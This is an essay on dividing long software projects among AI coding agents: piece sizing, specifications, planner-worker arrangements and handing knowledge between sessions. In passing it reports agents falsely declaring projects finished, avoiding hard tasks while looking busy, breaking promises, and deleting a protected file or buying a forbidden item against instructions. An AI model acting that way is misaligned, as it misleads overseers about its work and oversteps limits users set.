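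For example, suppose agents succeed on 98% of eight-hour pieces in half of all projects (the easy ones) and on 76% in the other half. The average is 87%, as before. But 21 pieces in a row succeed 33% of the time instead of 5%, and nearly all of those successes are in the easy projects. In this case, cutting a project up does no harm. The planner can also try a few pieces to learn which kind of project it is. If the first five all succeed at the first attempt, the chance that the project is easy rises from 50% to 78%.

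*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. For one model, GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended before the agent finished the first subtask rose from 1% on tasks of up to five minutes to 25% on tasks of two hours or more. About a third of its runs on those long tasks failed, so most of the failures came before the first subtask was finished. This fits the idea that getting started is the risky part, but it isn't conclusive. Every task had three to six subtasks whatever its length, so the first subtask of a long task was also larger.

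Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than multiplied errors would predict, but their calculation for one model, Qwen3 30B, understates the difference in task length. The model succeeded on 76% of the shortest tasks and 22% of tasks lasting 30 to 120 minutes. They assumed the longer tasks were about four times as long as the shortest, which predicts 33% success. In human time they are at least six times as long, which predicts at most 19%, slightly less than the model achieved. Across all ten models, the failure rate per unit of task length seems to fall rather than rise, since average success dropped from 76% to 60% and then 51% as tasks got longer, but was 52% on the longest.

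They also found that software scores, which gave credit for partly finished tasks, fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing scores barely changed. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight actions from an agent, compared with 15 to 25 for software tasks of the same length. A planner who sizes pieces only by human hours will therefore misjudge some of them badly.

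### Pieces that fail every time

Retries help less if the same pieces keep failing. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an agent's runs on a task had the same result for 83% of agent-task pairs. If each run succeeded independently at the rate predicted from the task's length, this would happen for about 60% of pairs.

In the 21-piece example, suppose the agent cannot do one piece in 20, however often it tries. The chance that a project contains no such piece is 0.95^21, or 34%, and retries cannot raise the project's chance of success above that. With one impossible piece in 100, the limit is 81%. If a piece has failed three times, the planner has to try something else, such as splitting it differently or giving it to another model or a person. A good check is useful even when every attempt fails, because it shows which piece the planner needs to handle differently.

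Pieces can also be too small. Nguyen and Fithian found that agents succeed hardly more often on two-minute tasks than on 30-minute ones, so cutting below half an hour mostly adds chances to fail. If an agent fails on 2% of tasks at either length, it completes a half-hour piece 98% of the time, but it completes all 15 of the two-minute pieces that would replace it only 74% of the time. Very small pieces make sense when votes or checks take almost no effort, as in the Hanoi puzzle.

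Agents' reliability on short software tasks is uncertain. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would be 99% reliable on tasks of up to about 35 minutes if its failure rate is constant, but only up to about two minutes if the rate falls during the task with k at 0.6. METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and Ord notes that it gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long. He thinks we can't tell from the data which curve is right.

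### Whether difficulty levels off

In all these calculations, a month of work is harder for an agent than a week. Under the team-time conjecture that Cotra relayed, the difference may be small because much of the extra work in a long project could be split up. If so, each doubling of human time should add less difficulty than the one before, once projects are long enough to divide.

Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of difficulty show no sign of this. Above 30 minutes, each doubling of task length adds roughly the same amount of difficulty, up to the longest tasks at about 30 hours.

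That is weak evidence against the conjecture. Thirty hours is less than one working week, and division becomes worthwhile in projects of about a month. METR's suite also has few long tasks and leaves out tasks that people can trivially split. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the pattern continues in longer tasks, where they say the curve could become unusually flat or unusually steep.

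The figures for eight-hour pieces are based on tasks that METR has measured. The 5% and 19% for a whole month are extrapolations, because a month is more than five times as long as the longest of those tasks. If difficulty levels off somewhere after 30 hours, both percentages are too low, and a planner should use larger pieces than the tables suggest.

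## Specifying the pieces and assigning them to agents

### Where to cut

After settling how large the pieces should be, a planner has to decide where each one begins and ends. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), David Parnas, a computer scientist then at Carnegie Mellon University, argued against dividing a program by the order in which it will run, with one piece for reading the input, one for processing it and one for printing the result.

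Parnas's example is a program that makes an index in which readers can look up a title under any of its words. The program repeatedly moves the first word of each title to the end, then sorts all the resulting lines. "Parallel coding agents" also appears as "coding agents parallel" and "agents parallel coding". Parnas thought a good programmer could write the program in a week or two, so it is roughly as much work as a leading agent can now do in one go.

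He divided it into modules, parts that different people can write separately, in two ways. In the first design, the modules follow the steps. One reads the titles into memory, one makes the shifted lines, one sorts them, one prints them, and a fifth runs the other four in order. Each works directly on the data in memory, so every module's programmer has to know exactly how the titles are stored.

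The second design adds a module that only stores titles. The other modules can access the text only by calling its functions, for example to get the third character of the second word of line ten. Only the programmer of the storage module knows how the characters are arranged in memory. Parnas then listed five changes that someone might want later and worked out which modules each would affect.

| Later change | Modules affected if they follow the steps | Modules affected if each hides a decision |
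|---|---|---|
| The input has a new format | Input | Input |
| The titles no longer all fit in main memory | All | Storage |
| The characters are packed differently | All | Storage |
| The program stores the shifted lines in full instead of a list of where they start | Shifting, sorting, printing | Shifting |
| The program sorts lines only when it needs them | Sorting, printing | Sorting |

If adapting one module takes two hours, changing how the titles are stored takes ten hours in the first design and two in the second. An agent with a 40-hour horizon and a constant failure rate would adapt one module correctly 97% of the time, but all five only 84% of the time.

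Parnas's rule is to list the design decisions that are difficult or are likely to change, and to hide each one inside one module. People can then start working separately sooner, because they need to agree only on the functions' names, inputs and outputs, rather than on the detailed layout of every shared table, as in the first design. The rule also has an advantage for agents that Parnas had no reason to consider. An agent can work on one module without the code of the others, so its instructions stay short.

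The rule depends on the planner guessing correctly which decisions will change. Hiding a decision can also make the program slower, because other modules must call functions to get data they could otherwise read directly. The slowdown hardly matters in an online shop, but in a database engine the programmer of the query module may need to know the decision that the rule would hide.

### What goes into the instructions

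*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) describes in unusual detail how the researchers specified work for agents. They had agents rebuild ten standard Linux utilities, including the search tool grep and the build tool make, from the published documentation. They barred the agents from looking at the existing source code or running the existing programs.

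A main agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, first turned the documentation into a checklist with one entry for each documented behavior, then wrote tests for every entry. Next it wrote a description of the program's architecture, including the main components and data structures, and a plan that listed every point the documentation omitted or left ambiguous. The agent suggested how to resolve each point, and a person decided. Another agent criticized the architecture description and the plan until it had no further objections.

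The coding started only after that, one checklist entry at a time. When entries didn't depend on each other, the main agent could give them to new agents working in parallel, each with only the instructions and code its entry required. The main agent used a cheaper model for simple jobs, such as fetching the manual page.

These pieces are features rather than hidden decisions in Parnas's sense, so two features of grep may well need the same data structure. The architecture document defines the shared structures before anyone writes a feature, so that each agent doesn't have to choose its own.

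Shafique and colleagues fed the finished utilities random input to see whether they crashed or hung, and found them typically as reliable as the human-written ones, and often more so. But the documentation for these programs existed before the project began, and the agents still found gaps in it that a person had to fill. Someone building a new product also has to write the equivalent of that documentation.

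Good instructions can greatly lengthen the tasks that agents can handle. In February 2026, when Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, Cotra judged in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that agents already had a horizon of more than 100 hours on certain extremely well-specified tasks, such as writing a browser or a C compiler or porting a large game. That would be at least eight times as long, but the instructions don't account for all of the difference. Such work is also unusually easy to check, because programmers can compare it with existing browsers and compilers or with the original game.

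LogicStar's *CodeTaste* separates the two effects better, because the same tests apply whether the instructions are good or bad. It is a benchmark of 100 large refactorings, which are changes to a program's structure that preserve its behavior, all made by programmers in open-source projects. With detailed instructions, agents scored up to 69.6% on matching the programmers' changes. When told only which area of the code needed improvement, the best agent scored 7.9%. One agent that was supposed to improve the organization and naming of some code only corrected spelling mistakes in class names.

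A low score doesn't prove that a change was bad, since there is often more than one sensible way to reorganize a program. The models tested were also older, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Still, the agents could carry out most of a restructuring that someone else had worked out, but they rarely came up with it themselves. *CodeTaste* reports that planning before editing helped, but the agents remained far below the human standard.

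### When the specification costs more than it saves

Cotra guesses that it might take two months to divide a six-month project cleanly. At 167 hours a month, that is 334 hours of specification for a 1,002-hour project.

If a person writes the specification and agents do everything else, the person gets at most three times as much done as before, however fast and cheap the agents are. The person also has to accept or reject the results. With eight-hour pieces there are about 125 of them. In general, the gain is

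1 / (s + r/8)

where s is the specification's share of the project's solo time and r is the number of hours the person spends on each piece after handing it out. With s at one third and half an hour per piece, the gain is 2.5. With two hours per piece it is 1.7, and at about five hours and 20 minutes it is gone.

Mistakes in the specification also use up the time saved. Suppose the planner spends half an hour on each piece, then has to revise the specification several times, and each revision takes 167 hours, half the original effort. After three revisions the planner has spent nearly 900 hours, and a fourth makes the arrangement slower than writing the program alone. Parnas's rule helps here because a revision that affects one module takes much less time than one that affects them all.

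The comparison is less favorable to the agents in calendar time. Three people who could divide the project perfectly would finish it in two months, when the specification for the agents would only just be ready. Real teams lose time to communication, as Brooks pointed out, but they also need a much less precise specification.

The one-third share is the weakest assumption in this estimate. Where a manual and a test suite already exist, the share might be 5%, and with half an hour of review per piece, the gain would be almost ninefold. Reviewing the pieces would then take more of the planner's time than specifying them.

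If an AI writes the specification, most of the human hours disappear, but the specification may not be good enough. On METR's type of curve, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would complete a 334-hour planning task 11% to 16% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for the whole six-month project. Those figures extend the curve far beyond any task METR has measured. They also leave out the difficulty of retrying a planning task. No automatic test can check a plan, so a bad one may look fine until the agents return pieces that don't fit together.

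But work can start before the specification is finished. An AI planner can specify ten pieces, look at the results and then specify the next ten, so its early mistakes affect only part of the project. This works badly with human workers, who would have to wait for instructions and put up with constant changes, but neither is a problem for agents. So Cotra's guess of two months may be fair for a complete plan written by a person but much too high for a plan that an AI keeps revising.

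### Human planners and AI planners

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) came close to directly comparing human and AI planners by giving both the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8. They wrote eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. A person or a model planned the experiments and described them in words. The agent then wrote the code, which the planner never saw, ran the experiments, and reported the results.

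Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, and 120 hours of clock time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field beforehand, and barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard for the models.

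Claude Opus 5.5 beat that standard. It was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). If an expert needed 23 hours on the chip to reach a given score, Opus 5.5 would typically need ten. Its attempts cost an average of $282, compared with an average of $9,123 for the experts' attempts, which was mostly salary.

These planners did much of what a software planner does every day. They gave an instruction, read a report on work they hadn't seen, and decided what to ask for next. Opus 5.5 did this better than professionals. But there was only one worker, who ran one experiment at a time, so the planner never had to divide a product into parts that fit together.

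The planner could also get a numerical score for each attempt, typically in under ten minutes. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much this mattered by hiding the scores and the scoring method on four of the problems. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison favored the experts, who had been able to see their scores. A software planner's situation is usually closer to the test without scores. Tests can show that a checkout page works, but there is no quick score for whether the checkout should have been a separate module.

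The models tended not to check whether an improvement was due to chance, which would matter in software too. The strongest experts first repeated an experiment to measure how much its results varied, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated experiments. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually made one change at a time.

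For one of the judgment tasks in METR's November report, Kinniment and colleagues had models design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of the designs useful. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

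Opus 5.5 beat the experts at directing experiments but was borderline at designing evaluations. The most likely reason is that in TasteVal someone else had already decided what counted as success. An evaluation designer has to decide that, as does a planner who writes the test for a piece of a project. METR (2026) saw a similar weakness in June, when Claude Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on in an open-ended research task. On 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of its predecessor, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions.

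METR's tasks are about research, and a useful new evaluation is much harder to invent than a test for a checkout page. Even experienced researchers disagree about what makes a good research plan. Anthropic had AI safety researchers rate research proposals for a benchmark of 92 paired comparisons, and estimated that human researchers agree with the benchmark's choices 77% of the time. METR's results are good evidence about whether an AI could plan a research programme, but weaker evidence about whether it could plan an online shop. For ordinary software, the CodeTaste result is more worrying, because it concerns choosing a good structure for a large body of code, which a planner must do to follow Parnas's rule.

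METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) similarly says that, where progress is easy to verify, agents inside AI companies complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but that they are significantly weaker at strategic judgment.

For now, the division of labour that Shafique and colleagues used looks sensible for most projects. An agent can draft the checklist, the tests and the plan, and a person can settle the questions it raises. This takes far fewer human hours than having a person write everything. However, if the agent doesn't notice that a requirement is ambiguous, it won't ask the person about it.

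### One agent at a time

Once the pieces have instructions, the simplest arrangement is for a single agent to work through them. It doesn't have to explain anything to another agent, and there is no risk of two agents editing the same file at once. Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 attempt their problems alone, writing and running its own code, and compared the results with those it got when it directed a second copy of itself. It was 0.80 times as efficient as the experts when it worked alone and 0.84 times as efficient when it directed the copy, which is no real difference. The single agent was also cheaper, at $101 per attempt compared with $190 for the pair and the models that monitored them.

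In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), at Google and other institutions, found that teams of agents did clearly worse than a single agent on some tasks. They compared single agents with several kinds of team in 180 combinations of model, team and task, with the same total allowance of text to read and write. In one group of tasks, from the game Minecraft, the player makes objects from raw materials, and each step changes what is left for the next. Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse on these tasks than a single agent. Because the allowance is fixed, messages between agents leave less of it for the work itself, and the team gains nothing from them when each step depends on the one before.

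They also found that teams brought little or no benefit on tasks a single agent could do more than about 45% of the time. If that holds for software, a planner shouldn't assign several agents to one piece within the 50% horizon. However, the study's original version included no programming tasks, and someone with a month-long project may be glad to spend more to finish sooner.

A single agent fails on large projects mainly because it is slow and because the early work drops out of its context window. It starts to repeat searches or contradict decisions from the first day, and it may report that the project is finished when half the tasks remain. Keeping notes helps, as the next section explains.

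### Equals with a shared list

Several agents can instead take pieces from a shared list, with none of them in charge. They don't have to wait for a planner, and a planner's misunderstanding of the project can't affect all their work. Anthropic's C compiler, which 16 agents built this way, is the best-known success. Kim and colleagues found that teams without a planner had a modest advantage in web search, where they beat a single agent by 9.2%, while a team with a planner beat it by only 0.2%. Searching goes better when agents follow different leads and tell each other what they find.

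Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, set out to run agents for weeks on a single project. Its *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) describes the first approach it tried, in which agents used a shared file to see what the others were doing and to claim tasks. To stop two agents from claiming the same task, the harness let only one at a time lock the file and change it. But agents kept the lock too long or failed to release it, and 20 agents got about as much done as two or three.

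Cursor then removed the locks and let any agent read the file at any time. An agent's attempt to change the file failed if another agent had changed it since the first agent read it. Agents no longer waited for locks, but with nobody responsible for the whole project, they avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Such a project looks busy from outside because the agents keep submitting code and the tests keep passing, even though the difficult tasks remain undone for weeks.

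Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents work together as equals in *CooperBench*, a set of more than 600 programming tasks. Each task assigns two agents different features to add to the same library. The agents work on separate copies of the code and can message each other. The harness then merges their work and runs the tests for both features. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features.

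The agents spent up to a fifth of their effort on messages to each other, which reduced conflicting edits but didn't make them succeed more often. Many messages were vague or came too late. Agents also failed to do what they had promised, or acted on a wrong idea of what the other agent was doing even after being told. These failures are easy to miss at first because each feature can pass its own tests and break only when someone combines the two.

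These were models from 2025 with horizons of around two hours, and newer ones may cooperate better. In TasteVal, splitting the work between two agents did no harm with Opus 4.8, which suggests that they do. But one agent gave instructions and the other carried them out, they never edited the same code, and other models checked the messages in both directions. It is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to the better model and how much to the clearer roles.

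### A planner with workers

Cursor's third attempt gave agents separate roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and could start more planners for particular areas. Workers each took one task, finished it without talking to other workers, and submitted the result. At the end of each cycle, another agent judged whether to continue. Cursor reports that this solved most of the coordination problems and let hundreds of agents work on one project. In about a week, the agents wrote a web browser of more than a million lines, though its size and the speed of the work don't show whether it was good.

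Cursor changed the models and instructions during its experiment, so it wasn't controlled, and Cursor sells the kind of product it was testing. Kim and colleagues provide better-controlled evidence that points the same way. On financial analysis, where agents can look into revenue, costs and market conditions separately, a planner with workers scored 80.9% higher than a single agent. The planner also caught many of the workers' mistakes. Relative to a single agent, errors multiplied 17.2 times in teams whose members had no contact with each other and 4.4 times in teams with a planner.

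Some evidence comes from programming, though only from short tasks. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *BOAD*, used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults from open-source projects. Earlier teams of agents with human-designed roles had brought only marginal gains on such work. Xu and colleagues used a model to generate specialists, such as one that finds the faulty lines, and tested them in different teams. Another model rated each specialist's own contribution, so that a useless one wouldn't get credit for its teammates' work. The system kept selecting specialists that had done well, along with some it had hardly tried. The resulting teams beat both single agents and human-designed teams. A planner who copies the job titles of a human software team may therefore be choosing the wrong roles.

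Even a good plan is useful only if the agents follow it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, gave three open-weight models the plans they had written and let them work freely. On SWE-bench Verified, the models carried out the steps in the planned order in only 12% to 25% of runs. That share was a third to a half for the shortest plans and under 4% for plans of more than ten steps. When the harness controlled the order of the steps, the success rate rose from 36% to 44%. Of the four planning methods that Oota and colleagues tried, a planner that hands subgoals to workers did best on these programming tasks.

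An agent may have a good reason to depart from a plan, such as discovering that the plan was wrong. But if another agent is relying on the plan, even a good change can break that agent's work. For example, if a worker changes the API without telling anyone, the client program will break.

A team with a planner can fail in several ways that are visible early. If one agent has to approve all the work, finished pieces pile up waiting for it. Cursor added an agent to combine the workers' results and resolve conflicts, but removed it because it delayed the others more than it helped. The planner can also have too much to do. In a later post, *Towards self-driving codebases* (2026), Cursor describes an agent that had to plan, assign and review work all at once. It paused at random, started coding itself, and gave out only a few narrow tasks.

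Bad instructions do more damage in this arrangement than in the others, because every worker receives some version of them. Cursor told its planners to implement the published standards for web browsers without saying which parts mattered most, and agents spent a lot of effort on features that hardly any website uses. Each worker did what its task required, so its own tests could pass. The mistake shows up only when someone compares the list of finished pieces with what the customer wanted. It is best to do this after the first dozen pieces, when there is little work to redo.

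## Passing knowledge from one piece to the next

When one agent finishes a piece and another starts the next, whatever the first one learned has to reach the second through the code or through notes. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the most important part can't be passed on this way. He thought that the main product of programming is the programmers' own understanding of how the program deals with the world, and that the documents are secondary.

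Naur called this understanding a theory. A programmer who has it can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the real world and why it is the way it is. They can also see how best to change the program, by noticing that a new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur thought that no rules could capture such resemblances, just as none tell people how to recognize a face or a tune.

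His main example is a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the computer can run. Group A had written a good one. Group B had to write a compiler for a slightly larger version of the same language, on a different computer, and decided to build on group A's work. Group A gave group B the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice.

Group A found that several of group B's major proposals for adding the new features made no use of what the compiler could already do, although the documentation discussed it at length. These proposals were patches that would have ruined the design. Group A saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but various additions had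 made it ineffective.

Naur concluded that new programmers must work alongside people who already have the theory. He called it "strictly impossible" to recover the theory from documents alone. If the original team has gone, he advised throwing the program away and letting a new team solve the problem from scratch, which he thought would cost no more.

If he was right, each new agent that a planner assigns to a piece is in group B's position, with no group A to correct it. But his evidence consists of a few cases that he had seen or heard about. In the compiler case, the documents contained the facts that group B needed, but its programmers failed to see that those facts applied. An agent can reread all the documentation before every change, which few people would do, but it may still fail to see which facts apply. The CodeTaste benchmark gives some reason to worry, since agents given only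 a general area to improve rarely found the restructuring that programmers had chosen.

### What the knowledge is worth

Kwa and colleagues hired contractors to fix issues in METR's software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The researchers used just five issues, one of which they split in two, and they have times from both groups for only four of the resulting six tasks. Maintainers also scored the solutions from 0 (needs a fundamental rewrite) to 1 (acceptable unchanged).

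| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time | Best agent's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 76 minutes | 0.88 |
| Issue 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 5.7 | 93 minutes | 0 |
| Issue 9, second half | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | 64 minutes | 1.0 |
| Issue 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 18.6 | 88 minutes | 0.02 |

The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and all scored zero on the two tasks without contractor times. Issue 11 was among the easiest for a maintainer, who only had to write simple comments in ten files. None of the agents' roughly 30 runs completed it, which is surprising for a five-minute task but much less so for a 90-minute one.

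Contractors often didn't know the tools and techniques and had to find out what a particular program was for, while the agents knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of the code base. Notes for an agent should therefore spend little space on how common tools work and much more on what is specific to the project.

The ratios may also exaggerate the difference on longer work. In all four cases the contractor needed between 64 and 93 minutes more than the maintainer, even though issue 8 took the maintainer four times as long as the others. That looks more like a fixed delay of about 80 minutes to learn the code than a delay that grows with the task. If so, a repair that takes a maintainer an hour would take a newcomer about two hours and 20 minutes, rather than the 5 to 18 hours the ratios imply. Four short tasks are too few to settle which is right, and the contractor's solution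 to issue 8 still needed changes.

If the extra time a new worker needs doesn't depend on the size of the piece, that would be another reason to avoid very small pieces. At 80 extra minutes per worker, dividing a month-long project into 21 eight-hour pieces would add 28 hours. Dividing it into 168 one-hour pieces would add 224 hours, more than the project itself. Agents read much faster than people, so they need less extra time, but they still have to find the right things to read.

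### How agents hand over work

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published in November 2025, compares the problem to a project staffed by engineers who work in shifts and remember nothing of the shift before. In its example, agents build a copy of the chat website claude.ai:

1. In the first session, an agent expands the user's request into a list of more than 200 features, such as opening a new chat and getting an answer. Each has steps for testing it, and the agent marks all of them as failing.
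2. The same agent writes a setup script and starts a progress file. It also starts a version history, which records every change to the code.
3. A new agent begins with an empty context window and reads the progress file and the version history to find out where the work stands.
4. It works on one feature at a time and leaves the code in good order, so that its successor doesn't have to clean up first.
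5. It records what it has done, and the next session starts again from step 3.

Without this structure, Anthropic's agents tended to attempt the whole website at once and run out of context window halfway through a feature, so the next agent had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, an agent would see that a lot already worked and declare the job finished. The feature list guards against both mistakes. VentureBeat noted that Anthropic had demonstrated the method only on web applications.

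A harness can also keep the same session going by replacing the older part of the conversation with a summary, which programmers call compaction. In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic compared this with starting fresh sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as its context window filled. Fresh sessions fixed this where compaction didn't, but they made the harness slower and more complicated. Opus 4.5 largely lacked the problem, so the engineer went back to one continuous session with compaction.

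With Opus 4.6, the engineer also stopped dividing the construction work into pieces. The agent then built a browser-based music production program, working coherently for more than two hours. A separate checking agent found that several central features appeared on screen but didn't work. For instance, users couldn't drag clips along the timeline.

The longer a project runs, the more of its early details are lost through repeated summarizing. If each summary keeps 90% of the details that will matter later, a detail from the first day has a 59% chance of surviving five successive summaries and a 12% chance of surviving 20. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that it is hard to know in advance which details a later step will need. Its solution is to store a complete log of the session outside the context window, where the agent can reread any part of it.

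OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a similar change to Codex, the company's coding agent. Astra can keep notes across context windows instead of repeatedly condensing its work into a single summary, which might leave out why a repair failed or how a component behaves. It can also search earlier windows for a requirement or test result missing from its notes. The feature was experimental at launch, and OpenAI gave no figures for how much it helps on long projects.

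Astra is good at finding things in long texts. It scored 96% on a retrieval test with texts of roughly 400,000 to 750,000 words, up from its predecessor's 74%. But an agent searches only if it suspects there is something to find, and group B didn't suspect anything was there.

### Whether an agent has unwritten knowledge

Naur believed that a program's theory can't be separated from the people who hold it. An agent's accumulated knowledge is different, because the model doesn't change while it works. Everything it has learned about a project since the first day is in the text it has read and written. If a harness could copy all of that text to a new session, the new agent would know everything the old one knew. Knowledge gets lost because the text no longer fits in the context window or someone chose to leave part of it out.

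The same limit applies when a single agent does the whole project. Its session will outgrow the context window many times in a month of work, and each time the harness has to select what to keep, so one long session is also a series of handovers.

An agent may also fail to use information that is still in its context window. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes an agent that was told to shop for new goods only but added a refurbished item after a long series of pages. Another agent deleted a system file despite an early instruction not to modify such files. Both instructions were still in the context window.

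A complete log also makes it possible to bring group A back. In Anthropic's system, a harness can reopen a stored session and continue from the last event. A planner could then ask the agent that built the storage module whether a proposed change fits its design. Human developers can answer such questions only while they still work at the company and remember the design.

Some evidence suggests that short handovers can be enough, though it doesn't come from software projects. *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested a harness on 104 everyday tasks, such as researching a subject and producing a report. The harness divides a task into at most six subtasks. Each subtask passes on a short answer and any files it has made, but not the detailed record of its work. Dividing the tasks raised the average score from 77.1% to 80.4% and the average time from 28 to 38 minutes.

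Zheng and colleagues kept the harness's memory on in every version they compared, because without it the agents lost their place or overflowed the context window and couldn't finish. So the agents could do everyday tasks without most of the record, but they still needed some memory. A month of programming produces many more details that could matter later than everyday tasks do.

### Old errors in the history

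A fresh session also leaves the previous agent's mistakes behind. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) measured how much a model's earlier errors affect its later work. Each model got a table that assigned a number to each of 100 common words. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first turn right. Yet even the best model in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time.

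To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. They checked whether the model added correctly at turn 100, whatever total it started from. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect when the history had no errors, so the length of the history alone wasn't the problem. But their accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors rose, probably because models learn in training to continue a text the way it began, and a history full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

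Showing the model only the last few turns helped considerably. This task requires only the latest total, so hiding the earlier turns does no harm. But a programmer who could see only the last few changes to a database engine would soon break older code.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Leading coding agents now reason this way, but results from 2026 suggest that the problem has shrunk, not gone away, so there is still a case for fresh sessions. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave 11 reasoning models failed attempts at problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles. Their new attempts resembled the failed ones and were less often right, even when the models were told in the prompt that the earlier attempt was wrong. The effect was smallest in the strongest models.

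*Pigeonholing* (2026) found that earlier mistakes could make models fail even on problems they usually solved. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on a problem with wrong answers in the history had a correlation of about 0.5 with its accuracy without them, so doing well on a problem normally protected it only partly from the effect of earlier mistakes. Both studies came out in the first half of 2026, before the current leading models.

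Coding agents get feedback that these tests mostly leave out. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), coding agents often overlook their own mistakes but recover because error messages and test results expose them. Agents that operate ordinary computer programs notice their mistakes more often but get stuck because they lack such feedback. Reasoning also seems to help agents recover. In the failed runs that Kwa and colleagues examined, an early GPT-4 model kept repeating a failed action in 12 of 31 runs, while o1, which reasons before it acts, did so in only two of 32.

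The calculations for a project of 21 eight-hour pieces assumed that repeated attempts at a piece are independent. Given these results, an agent that can see its failed attempt will probably produce something similar, so a second try in the same session helps less than the calculations imply. A fresh session makes the attempts more independent.

However, deleting the history can make agents do worse. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) found that this happens when the harness removes a mistake from the record but not from the environment. If a database change stopped halfway, for example, an agent with a clean record would assume that all the tables had the same layout, when half still had the old one. The paper also cites an experiment in which agents that retried from a clean context repeated the failed command most often, because they had no record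 of the failure.

A planner should therefore start the retry in a fresh session, with a short note on what failed and what state the attempt left the project in. The note should leave out the failed code, though the agent may still find it in the project's files. It is less clear how strongly a short description of a failure pulls an agent towards the same mistake, because the models in the *Contextual Drag* experiments were given the failed attempt itself.

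### Lessons from earlier subtasks

In *Structurally Aligned Subtask-Level Memory for Software Engineering Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a more selective way of passing on experience. Their agents worked through the 500 faults in SWE-bench Verified, starting with an empty memory. Each agent divided its work into four kinds of subtask: analyzing the problem, reproducing the fault, editing the code and verifying the repair. After each subtask, a model judged whether it had gone well and stored a short lesson. When a new subtask began, the harness found the most similar earlier subtask of the same kind and showed the agent the lesson from it.

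This raised the share of faults repaired by an average of 4.7 percentage points across four models. A memory that stored one summary for each whole repair raised it by only about half a point. Shen and colleagues explain the difference with two similar-sounding requests, to fix a login button and to fix a login timeout. The first may concern the web page and the second the server, so advice from one can mislead an agent working on the other. But changing a search bar may involve the same kind of edit as fixing the login button.

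Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest of the four models, gained only 2.3 points, while the other three gained between 3.9 and 6.8. Among those three, a better model didn't consistently gain less, so the results don't show how much today's far stronger models would gain. The harness removed details specific to one code base, such as file paths, before storing a lesson, so the agents passed on general skill at repairing software, which a strong model may already have. Naur was concerned with knowledge of a particular program, which the experiment hardly tested.

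### What to write down

Cotra's point that far more documentation is practical for agents than for people applies to reading it as well as writing it. Suppose each of 21 sessions leaves a 1,000-word note, and each new session reads all the earlier ones once. The sessions would read 210,000 words in total, which would take people about 14 hours but would cost roughly $3 at the launch price of GPT-6 Astra. In practice a model processes its notes again at each step, which multiplies the cost, but the total is still small compared with a programmer's salary.

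Because reading notes takes so little effort, a worker should record failed approaches and odd observations as well as results. This partly addresses Newman's worry that small lessons from different pieces are never combined, provided the planner reads the notes with the whole plan in mind. Dividing the program as Parnas advised also reduces what the notes need to cover. In *Using AI agents in long-lived software projects*, Ayende recommends clear boundaries for the same reason in systems that have to last for decades.

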